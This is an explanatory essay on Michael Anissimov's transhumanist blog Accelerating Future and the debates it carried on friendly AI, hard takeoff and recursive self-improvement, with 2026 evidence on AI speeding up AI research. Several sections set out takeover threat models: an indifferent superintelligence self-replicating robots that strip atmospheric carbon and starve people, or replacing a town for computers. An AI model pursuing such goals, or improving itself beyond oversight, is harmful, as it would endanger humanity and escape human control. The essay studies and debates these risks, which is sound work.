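# Accelerating Future on friendly AI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

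## The blog, its author and the ideas it passed on

Accelerating Future was a blog about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human capacities. Michael Anissimov, a science and technology writer, started it in 2006 and was still posting in 2011. He wrote for general readers and considered artificial intelligence the most important technology. He argued that an AI that could improve its own design might come to outclass humanity altogether, and that whether people survived would depend on the goals its makers had given it. Most of the reasoning came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to work on the problem. Anissimov was media director of the institute, which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

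Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the range of intellectual tasks that people can, unlike a chess program, which handles only one. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual work. Speed alone would not make a mind superintelligent. According to MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a copy of a human brain running on very fast hardware would be faster than a human but not yet smarter. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at making further improvements. An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in ability that this might cause. The rise from roughly human level to superintelligence is called a hard takeoff if it takes minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff if it takes years or decades.

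Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to have, and keep, goals that are good for humanity. "Friendly" describes the AI's goals, not its manner. An unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals leave out human interests, whether or not it is hostile. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Anissimov mainly used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence and its consequences. Other people used the word quite differently, which caused him some trouble.

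### Subjects and readers

In July 2007 Anissimov ranked the ten technologies he thought most important to transhumanists in a post called *Top 10 Transhumanist Technologies*. He put AGI first, followed by mind uploading (the transfer of a person's mind to a computer), engineering on a planetary scale, and molecular manufacturing (the building of objects atom by atom). Next came self-replicating robots, cybernetic implants, space colonies, gene therapy, virtual reality and, in tenth place, cryonics (the preservation of bodies at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later). *Anissimov: Top 10 Transhumanist Technologies* (2007), a notice on another transhumanist blog, reproduced the ranking on 12 July and criticized it for leaving out neural interfaces.

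The full text, which the Lifeboat Foundation keeps on its site as Anissimov's *Top Ten Transhumanist Technologies*, is mostly optimistic. Anissimov expected that within a couple of decades, anti-ageing therapies would add more than a year of life expectancy for every year that passed. He wrote that nanotechnology could repair organs without surgery but could also produce mite-sized robots carrying enough poison to kill thousands, and that readers could help by donating to two organisations that worked on the danger.

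The case for AGI began with functionalism, the philosophical view that a mind is a pattern of information processing that materials other than neurons could carry. If so, Anissimov reasoned, a computer could have a mind, and by many estimates the fastest supercomputer of the day, Blue Gene/P, already exceeded the brain's computing power. This second step is weaker than it looks, because a fast enough computer still needs the right program. Anissimov relied on researchers to supply it. He named four, including Yudkowsky, and was confident that one "will eventually succeed". He then devoted a paragraph to the marvels that might follow before warning, in two sentences of a long article, that an AI without "empathic values" could bring "the doom of all". A January 2011 post, "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity", was entirely about the danger, and a writer at Discover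 quoted it at length.

People outside the institute read the blog. David Wood (2008), in a post also called *Accelerating Future*, recommended it as "a great watering hole" for anyone interested in enhancing human abilities. He singled out a step-by-step reply to a sceptic about nanotechnology and a piece that gently chided careless advocates of the Singularity. Socrates (2010), in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, the introduction to a podcast interview, reported that by June 2010 the blog had received over six million visits and its posts had reached the front pages of Digg and Reddit. World Transformed, in an undated publicity profile, put the audience at over 100,000 different visitors a month. The two figures are roughly compatible, as six million visits over about four years is somewhat more than 100,000 a month, but both come from material that promoted Anissimov.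 The blog also drew the attention of critics, and The New Atlantis' *There Is No ‘Undo’ Button for the Singularity* appears among a series of replies to Anissimov on that journal's blog about transhumanism.

### Anissimov's work for the institute

Anissimov was media director by June 2010, when Socrates introduced him under that title. He was also raising funds for the Lifeboat Foundation, which works on existential risks. From 2009 to 2012 he co-organised the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. These dates come from *Michael Anissimov*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The entry's edit history suggests that Anissimov supplied the wording himself. World Transformed credits him with co-creating the idea of the Summit in 2005, at the age of 21. The usual account names Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel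 as the founders of the first Summit, at Stanford in 2006. Both could be true, since Anissimov could have helped think of the conference without helping to stage it.

Anissimov explained the institute's ideas to the public both as an employee and on what World Transformed called his "personal blog", so agreement between the blog and the institute is not independent support for the view they share. The blog is better evidence of which parts of that view Anissimov thought general readers needed to hear.

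### What survives of the text

Anissimov did not always leave posts on Accelerating Future as he first wrote them. The New Atlantis reported that, during a quarrel over malware on the blog's server, he edited one post several times without noting the changes, removed a jab at the journal, and then deleted the post. The journal had kept a copy and published it. Other posts are available today because someone else reproduced them, either in full, as with the 2007 list, or in long extracts. *The three schools of Singularitarianism*, an article in the futurist webzine Futurismic, quotes much of an important post from 2009.

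A full copy is good evidence of what readers of the blog saw. An extract is reliable for its own words but poor evidence of the surrounding text, especially if a critic chose it. Anyone quoting Accelerating Future therefore has to say who preserved the text. An argument that survives only in Yudkowsky's writings has to be attributed to him, however likely it is that Anissimov repeated it.

### Three schools, one word

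Early in 2009 Kurzweil's plan for a "Singularity University" became public, and much of the backlash was against the word "Singularity" itself. Anissimov responded with a post saying that three schools of thought were using the word for three different things. Yudkowsky had devised this classification, as a blogger noted on 11 February in *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* (2009). Yudkowsky (2007) had set it out in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, published on the institute's blog on 30 September 2007 (MIRI, 2007). He attributes to each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

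The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technology helps to produce more technology, so the pace of change rises. People therefore underestimate the future when they expect roughly as much change as they have already lived through. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.

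Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who named the Singularity, represents the event horizon school. This school holds that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once technology produces something smarter, the future will differ in kind from the past. In its strong form, the thesis is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point. You would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

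The third school, that of the intelligence explosion, is based on a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence leads to further technology. For example, people with computer interfaces in their brains would probably use their improved minds to design better interfaces. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

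Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the world of 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the forecaster is claiming to predict what is unpredictable under the strong event horizon thesis. The forecaster is also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after machines have taken over the research, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion thesis.

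Strong unpredictability is also a problem for friendly AI, because if nobody could predict anything about a superintelligence, nobody could predict that giving it good goals would help. According to Futurismic, Anissimov sided with the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools, but he can have meant only the core claim of the event horizon school, because he went on to make predictions. He predicted that a superintelligence built with the selfish psychology that evolution gave animals would probably destroy humanity "before we even knew what happened". He thought that one without that psychology need not subjugate anybody, and that people who assumed it would were generalising from thousands of years of tribal warfare.

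In the passages that Futurismic preserved, Anissimov also used the scheme to judge which technologies mattered. He thought superintelligence would have a huge impact whether other technology was speeding up or standing still. A technology's relevance to humanity's future therefore depended largely on whether it helped to create superintelligence, and if so, whether the friendly or the unfriendly kind. "The rest is just decoration," he wrote, a harsh judgment that applied to most of his own 2007 list.

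One of Futurismic's readers asked whether a cure for AIDS was decoration too. The objection is strong if superintelligence is far off, because a cure would save many lives in the meantime. Anissimov's ranking requires superintelligence to be both fairly near and powerful enough to outweigh everything before it, and the three-schools scheme establishes neither. The blogger of 11 February disputed an earlier step, arguing that more intelligence need not bring a matching increase in technology, because pure thought like Einstein's accounts for little of science compared with Darwin's observations or Faraday's tinkering. This blogger found accelerating change the most convincing of the three schools, the one Anissimov most wanted to distance himself from.

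*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records that Singularity University, on Kurzweil's side, acquired both the Summit and the Singularity brand from the institute, which became MIRI. Yudkowsky complained on his website that the term had picked up "unsavory connotations", and he advised readers to forget it and attend to the issue.

### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's two texts

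The issue predates the institute. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Accelerating Future's site hosted a copy, which Yudkowsky (2013) linked to when he quoted the essay in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

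Good's argument is valid up to the conclusion that machines could design better machines. An explosion also requires a premise about how much better each machine is than its designer and how long the next one takes, which Good did not give. Yudkowsky conceded that many had gone on "to question Good's unquestionable", and the dispute over takeoff is largely about that premise. The thesis is also more specific than a forecast of faster growth. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, modelled an economy whose computers run copies of human minds and found that it might double in size within months, without any mind in it being smarter than a person.

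Yudkowsky's quotation from Good stops at the last invention. Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* gives the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Meeting that condition is the whole problem of friendly AI. The condition is also nearly circular, because people would need a machine that was already docile to teach them how to keep it docile. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument did not depend on the date.

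Yudkowsky took up the proviso in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length text of 2001 that proposed a way of designing an AI's goals. Its central claim was that an AI would not have human selfishness or resentment built in, so its makers could make friendliness its highest goal, derive its other goals from that one, and have it welcome correction where they had described friendliness badly. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler praised the text for beginning to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. Yudkowsky later declared on his website that everything he produced in 2002 or earlier was "completely obsolete".

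The central claim of Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", is that advanced AI could be a catastrophe or could help to prevent others, and that the outcome may depend mainly on the first AI to become powerful enough, in which case there would be no second attempt. He argues that good intentions would not be enough. The first communist revolutionaries sincerely expected to make people happier, and a programmer who built a political creed into an AI could be just as sincere and just as wrong. Anissimov had put the idea more simply to his readers in the 2007 list: "It's up to us to set the initial conditions appropriately".

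## Intelligence explosion and hard takeoff

The first premise of Anissimov's case was that smarter-than-human AI is likely and could arrive fast. He argued that it was likely in a 2009 reply to the science fiction writer Charles Stross, whose "21st Century FAQ" had played down the prospect of a Singularity. Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* reproduced the central passage. Anissimov called the Singularity "a very likely event" for any intelligent species that survives long enough to enhance its own intelligence, because people can engineer intelligence and early forms of the necessary technology already exist. Even if no mind could be qualitatively smarter than ours, he argued, people could copy intelligence as a computer program or share ideas through links between brains and computers. That alone would multiply science, logistics and every other capacity based on thought by "two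 to three orders of magnitude", or 100 to 1,000 times.

The claim about every intelligent species is bold, since we know of only one and it has not yet done this. Early forms of a technology are also weak evidence that the mature form will follow. Experimental fusion reactors existed in the 1950s, but none supplied a power grid when Anissimov wrote half a century later. Stross argued similarly in the comments at Futurismic that an engineer cannot plan around a technology that nobody has begun to design, least of all one that nobody can define. Anissimov answered that he was not counting on the Singularity. He wrote that many advocates thought it "entirely plausible" that a successful one would never happen, and that they worked for it because it mattered.

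### Possible, likely and sudden

Superintelligence could be possible without being likely, and likely without arriving suddenly. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, multiplied the probability of human-level AI within a century by the probabilities of the later steps, each conditional on the one before. Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put the first probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who gives each of three steps a probability of 0.8 ends up at about 0.5 for all three, while someone who gives each 0.3 ends up below 0.03.

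The copying argument supports only the first claim, and only in a weak form. A thousand cooperating copies of an able scientist might together outperform any human across nearly all intellectual work, and in that sense they would be a superintelligence. But they might still be unable to solve a problem that is beyond every able scientist. The argument does not make superintelligence likely, because it applies only if somebody has already turned a mind into a program. It also does not show that the change would be sudden, because running a thousand copies takes a thousand times the hardware, even if copying the software takes moments.

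*AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry that lists Anissimov among the writers on the subject, summarises Yudkowsky's separate reasons for expecting a fast takeoff. One was that large resources, such as computers, might be unused when the first capable AI appeared. Another was that the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans produced a huge difference in ability, so a small improvement to an AI might do the same. The comparison shows that small changes can have large effects, but not how long an AI would need to find the next one, since evolution took millions of years to make the genetic changes.

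### A worked example

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, listed Stross's novel *Accelerando* as an example of a soft takeoff. A takeoff is hard or soft depending on whether each improvement takes less time than the last.

| Each later doubling takes | Three doublings | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| half as long as the one before | 21 months | just under 24 months |
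| the same time | 36 months | 10 years |
| half as long again as the one before | 57 months | about 113 years |

In the first row, the doubling times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. Their sum never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit within two years. Physical limits would stop a real process before then. Ability has grown only eightfold by month 21, and nearly all the growth comes in the last three months. The second row shows steady exponential growth. The third starts just as fast but soon becomes very slow.

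Which row applies depends on how much faster a better AI does research and how much harder the next improvement is. Suppose that doubling an AI's ability doubles the speed of its research. If every doubling requires the same amount of work, each takes half as long as the last. If each requires twice as much work as the last, they all take the same time, and if each requires three times as much, each takes one and a half times as long as the last. An advocate quoted in *Against The Singularity* assumed the most favourable case, in which computing speed doubles after two years of AI research, then after one year, then after six months, leading to the "Singularity". *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that the work may grow faster than the ability to do it, so that the gains shrink. Recursive self-improvement therefore need not cause an explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence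 Explosions* notes that it might instead raise the speed of progress by some multiple, or fizzle out.

The speed of physical processes may also limit research. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, called the belief that intelligence alone solves problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism by thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply that is probably Anissimov's although the surviving copy has no byline, proposed that an AI could run experiments faster, on a smaller scale and in parallel, and could choose better what to test. It described a robotic system that already ran 1,536 chemical tests at once. It also suggested that an AI could supply the researchers by copying itself "thousands or millions of times".

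This answer works well for experiments that are short and numerous, but poorly for a question such as whether a drug extends human life, because a million parallel trials take as long as one. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* extends Kelly's objection to the whole economy, where factories and institutions move at human speed however quickly the models improve. That would delay the effects of a superintelligence more than its arrival, since an AI that rewrites software doesn't have to wait for biological processes, though it does have to wait for computers.

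### The exchange of June 2011

Two years later, Stross (2011) admitted in *Three arguments against the singularity* that he could not prove a hard takeoff impossible, but he thought it unlikely because it would start from a human-like machine, which hardly anyone would want. He argued that human intelligence grew out of human physiology and lasted because it helped primates to survive. People who pay for machines want useful work from them, so they would not want machines that needed sleep, were lazy or moody, or had motives of their own. A conscious AI would also raise the question of whether switching it off was murder, which might lead society to restrict the research. Stross expected AIs that treated their users' needs as their own and were very unlikely to boost their own intelligence. He did not forecast a slow takeoff either.

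This argument is about demand, so a few determined builders would be enough to refute it. One of Stross's readers offered to name half a dozen people who would build such a machine tomorrow. In a reply that The New Atlantis quoted, Anissimov wrote that he and his allies wanted AIs that would try to bootstrap themselves.

The Forbes writer Alex Knapp raised a different objection. Knapp (2011), in *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?*, doubted that anyone knew how to build human-level AI. So much about human thinking was unknown, Knapp argued, that nobody could yet measure the gap between human and machine intelligence, let alone work around it. The celebrated programs were narrow. Chess computers were excellent at tactics but so weak at strategy, Knapp wrote, that grandmasters could still beat them. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show Jeopardy! mainly because it was quicker to the buzzer,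 and it did worse as the questions became more abstract. Computers were good at calculation and retrieval, but much less good at recognising patterns, handling ambiguity or learning. Knapp expected Moore's Law to run out in about fifteen years and the limits on AI to last for centuries.

In his post "Responding to Alex Knapp at Forbes", Anissimov replied that engineers had not needed to copy a bird to produce flight or a fish to produce a submarine, and that intelligence was "not mystically different". The analogy counts against the view that an AI must replicate a brain, but it does not show that anyone knew another way to build one, and Knapp's main point was that nobody did. Knapp had called Anissimov's talk of a workaround "magical thinking", but later apologised for the phrase, according to Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2*. Anissimov next brought up Bayesian models of the brain.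 He then urged Knapp and Stross to support work on beneficial AI even if they thought true AI was a million years away, which may be good advice but has no bearing on whether AI is feasible.

Alexander Kruel, commenting on the dispute at LessWrong, thought that Anissimov had misread the sceptics. His example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many such programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Kruel wrote that nobody doubted that an intelligence could be unlike a human one, but that sceptics doubted whether anyone could find a useful approximation of AIXI. He thought this was much harder than understanding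 the brain. Another commenter replied that the theory of prediction behind AIXI had immense practical importance.

Kruel was right that a definition does not show how to build the thing it defines. But the method that has since worked, enlarging neural networks, requires neither an understanding of the brain nor a direct approximation of AIXI. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. AIXI also predicts by favouring short descriptions of what it has observed, so the commenter who defended the theory had a point about the principle.

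### What has become of Knapp's objections

Knapp's remark about chess was out of date when he made it, because the program Deep Fritz had beaten the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. His claims that computers are narrow and are poor at learning, recognising patterns and handling ambiguous language no longer hold. A single model can now write code, solve science problems and act as a general assistant. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) how developers teach models these skills through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for a century and a half.

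Knapp was right that human thought is poorly understood, but AI has advanced without that understanding. People still dispute whether any current system can do the full range of human intellectual work, so his forecast of centuries is not strictly refuted, but his reasons for it mostly no longer hold. Stross's reason no longer holds either, because AI companies now deliberately use their models to build better ones.

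### Has anyone shown a hard takeoff?

Results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis make superintelligence look much more likely than it did in 2011. They are weaker evidence that it will come suddenly, because proving a theorem, unlike developing a drug, requires no laboratory work. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption about speed in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in Philosophical Studies. Harris summarizes the paper's target as rapid recursive self-improvement. Thorstad argues that the growth this requires is implausible and that its defenders must provide unusually strong evidence for it. Good ideas become harder to find, and keeping Moore's Law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Growth also stalls at the slowest part of the process, and hardware meets physical limits. Exponential increases in computing power have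 often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings.

Despite these reasons to expect the second or third row of the table, recent measurements show that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four gave strong evidence of acceleration, which came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every 7 months and has doubled about every 3.5 months for models released since 2024. The doubling time has therefore halved once, whereas in the first row of the table it halves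 at every step.

The steepest change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Pachocki published the figures for 13 OpenAI models, tested on a sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

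There are more ordinary explanations for the steep fall in perplexity than an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the fall is partly catching up and need not continue.

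Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. The sudden bend in OpenAI's loss curve does not appear in two broader indices of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a METR note from December.

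The best evidence about the feedback loop itself comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which Cotra (2026) analyses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR's investigators found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. The public version of the report leaves out most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

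Cotra calculates how much help from AI this implies. Capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so doubling the pace of progress through better methods alone requires finding them two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and computers matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

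The extrapolation depends on that "if", and Cotra's square root also counts against it. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling the AI labour speeds up research only about 1.4 times. The doubling time then shrinks only if each doubling of ability takes less than 1.4 times as much work as the last. In the worked example, the limit was twice as much. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also questions whether AI caused the change at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. The two companies may have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning at different times.

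Nobody has yet shown a hard takeoff. Progress has accelerated, and AI very probably contributes to it, which is stronger evidence than Anissimov had in 2009. But a single doubling of the pace, even one caused entirely by AI, is compatible with every outcome on Forethought's list. To distinguish an explosion from a lasting but limited speed-up, researchers would have to see the pace double again, in less time, without a matching increase in computing power or another new training method to explain it.

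## Why a superintelligence would not be benign by default

The speed of a takeoff would matter much less if people could rely on a superintelligence to treat them well. In January 2011, Anissimov argued that they could not, in the post "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity". Long extracts survive because Kyle Munkittrick (2011) quoted and disputed them in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, written for Discover on 21 January.

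The "Yes" in the title suggests that Anissimov was agreeing with somebody, most likely the American broadcaster NPR. Its programme All Things Considered had just carried an item on the Singularity and the Singularity Institute, and arundelo (2011) opened a LessWrong discussion of it, *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*, on 11 January. Anissimov's post was out by 18 January, when *Around the Web* (2011), a list of links on Razib Khan's science blog, linked to it. The dates fit, but the surviving extracts do not mention the broadcast, so the connection is only probable. The word "Single" is missing from both the title in Khan's list and the post's address, so Anissimov may have changed the title later, as he changed the text of at least one other post.

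### The argument of the post

The extracts begin partway through, at a point where Anissimov already treats the complexity of morality as established. In order, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Common-sense morality is much more complicated than it looks.
2. An AI will not have this morality unless someone does the hard work of building it in.
3. An advanced AI could copy itself onto other computers, improve its own design, run experiments far faster than human scientists and develop machines that reproduce themselves.
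4. Human life depends on narrow physical conditions, such as breathable air and a surface temperature within a few dozen degrees of today's.
5. An AI pursuing some other goal could therefore ruin or end human life without any malice, "simply by not taking our preferences into account".

Anissimov's argument rests mainly on the claim that someone has to build morality into a superintelligence. People usually respect one another's wishes to some degree, and he thought this led them to expect the same from any intelligent being. He wrote that people respect human preferences only because they "happen to be programmed" to, and that these preferences "are not a magical mist" that can win over any type of mind.

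The conclusion is about what could happen, but the title ranks the danger above every other. To justify that ranking, Anissimov would also have had to show that somebody will probably build such an AI, that the builders will probably get its morality wrong, and that the result would be more likely or worse than, say, a nuclear war.

### Taking carbon from the air

Anissimov gave the example of AGIs that "decided to remove the atmosphere or otherwise alter it to pursue their goals". He did not say there what the goals might be, but his list of future technologies suggests one. The list includes machines that draw carbon from the air to build carbon robots, and an AI's only goal might be to have as many of these robots as possible.

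The air holds about 900 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it in carbon dioxide. If two-thirds of that were removed, most crops would hardly grow. If the AI started with one robot containing a kilogram of carbon, and the number of robots doubled every month, they would use up that two-thirds in about 49 months, or four years (ignoring any carbon dioxide the oceans released). Most people would then starve, even though the AI had never made any decision about people. It would have taken the carbon because it had a use for it and nothing in its goal counted against taking it.

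Splitting that much carbon dioxide would take at least thirty times the energy that humanity uses in a year. Sunlight delivers that much energy to the Earth's surface in under three days, so energy alone would not rule the project out. Lifting the whole atmosphere out of the Earth's gravity, however, would take about sixty years' worth of all the sunlight that strikes the planet, so altering the air is the more serious of the two possibilities in Anissimov's example.

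The danger here comes almost entirely from self-replication. This is physically possible, since plants build copies of themselves out of air, water and sunlight. Nobody has made a machine that can do it, but Anissimov expected a superintelligence to invent one.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had attacked this line of argument a few months earlier in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He was an adviser to the institute and had once held the title of its Director of Research. The institute had also helped fund OpenCog, his project to build an AGI. The institute's supporters had since filled the comments on his blog with warnings that he would kill everybody if OpenCog worked.

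Goertzel's name for their view was the Scary Idea: anyone who advances toward AGI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to it, is highly likely to bring about "an involuntary end for the human race". He had found no clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from claims he had often heard:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
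- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon diverge into something with little respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
- A hard takeoff that does not begin with a provably friendly design is highly likely to produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the claim about random minds plausible and doubted the rest.

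He did not dispute the starting point of Anissimov's post, that human values are complex. He called them "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and much later, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he added that they are self-contradictory and incoherent. But he denied that they are fragile. He argued that values have changed throughout history and take many forms today, so they must be fairly robust.

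A commenter in *Ben Goertzel*, LessWrong's discussion of the post, thought this missed the main worry. The commenter was less concerned that roughly human values would drift than that programmers would underestimate how hard those values are to implement and settle for "hacky" solutions. The commenter's argument is stronger. Human values have changed a great deal, but always in human beings, whose needs and feelings have stayed much the same. That history is poor evidence about what would happen to an incomplete copy of those values in a machine with different needs or none.

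### Would intelligence bring empathy?

Goertzel thought it possible that morality comes with intelligence, in which case nobody would have to build it in. He suggested that enough real-world intelligence might bring "a sense of connectedness with the universe" that would discourage an AI from squashing other minds, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite.

A commenter on *Ben Goertzel* (2010) was much surer, arguing that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy. An AI that got rid of humanity, the commenter reasoned, would give up an endless series of mutually beneficial exchanges for a single short-term gain. Another reader asked how much empathy the commenter had for an E. coli bacterium. The commenter answered "zero", because nobody can have such exchanges with a bacterium. A superintelligence might have no empathy for humans for the same reason.

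Other readers brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with the less able, because nobody can do everything at once. A commenter named Nesov pointed out that the principle compares trading with people to ignoring them, while an AI might also be able to convert them into something more useful. Say a town's work is worth 10 units a year to an AI, and the land and energy that keep the town alive would yield 1,000 units if the AI filled them with computers. Trading with the town is better than ignoring it by 10 units, but replacing it is better than trading by 990. This assumes that the AI wants only output. An AI that cared even moderately about the town might forgo the extra 990 units, but then its values, rather than trade, would be protecting the town.

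Someone also mentioned psychopaths, who seem to get by without empathy. The commenter who had linked empathy to intelligence replied that psychopaths are not intelligent or long-lived enough to count, which makes the claim impossible to test on humans.

In a later debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, Goertzel also questioned whether an intelligent AI could have an all-consuming interest in something like the number pi. A reader of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* replied that plenty of real people are obsessed with pi. But according to Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel came to think that a superintelligence would most likely be indifferent to us. The robot-building AI in the example above is indifferent too, so Goertzel and Anissimov disagreed less about how a superintelligence would feel about people than about whether it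 would want anything they need to live.

One of Munkittrick's readers raised a better objection, writing that an AI's designers choose its motivation, so it made no sense to predict what an AI "would do" without describing the mechanism that drives it. This counts heavily against the claim about random minds, because no engineer picks a mind at random. It counts less against Anissimov, who was warning about what happens if nobody tries to make an AI benign. But he also needed to give a reason to think that designers who did try would fail, and the complexity of morality is only part of one.

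### Hitler, Gandhi and Cthulhu

Goertzel and Anissimov discussed the subject in an interview that the transhumanist H+ Magazine published on 20 April 2011. Anissimov asked, "Would you rather your AI be based on Hitler or Gandhi?" The question is effective for general readers because it reminds them that a powerful mind can have terrible goals and that the choice of goals matters.

A LessWrong commenter complained that it understated the problem. The commenter wrote that the range of possible minds is so large that the worst case would be closer to Cthulhu, the monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, than to Hitler. The complaint is fair by the standards of Anissimov's own January post. Hitler and Gandhi both needed food and air, and each wanted a future with at least some people in it, whereas the robot-building AI does not need the atmosphere.

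Anissimov also said in the interview that people mistake humanity for the highest possible level of intelligence, which he blamed on Judeo-Christian theology. "We're actually among the stupidest possible species smart enough to launch a civilization," he said. The same commenter asked how he could know this from a single example, and another replied that several earlier human species had failed to launch one. A reasonable argument for Anissimov's claim is that if intelligence evolves slowly and civilisation follows quickly once a species is clever enough, the first species to launch one will probably be only just clever enough. This supports the possibility of much greater intelligence, but has no bearing on whether that intelligence would be kind.

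### What language models learn, and what they do

The question about Hitler and Gandhi fits present-day AI better than the commenter could have expected. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing by and about both men. Nobody programmed common-sense morality into these models rule by rule, yet they can explain why it is wrong to read a friend's diary and when it might be excusable. Anissimov does not anticipate this in the surviving extracts from his post. Goertzel came somewhat closer. He thought people hold their values mostly as unspoken know-how, and that an AI would probably learn them best by interacting with people in real life, though that is still quite different from learning by reading.

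So Anissimov was wrong if he meant that an AI could not know human morality unless someone programmed it in. But knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A swindler, for example, has to know what the victim cares about. A model that has learned to predict text can write what a swindler would say as well as what an honest friend would say, so AI companies train it further to behave well.

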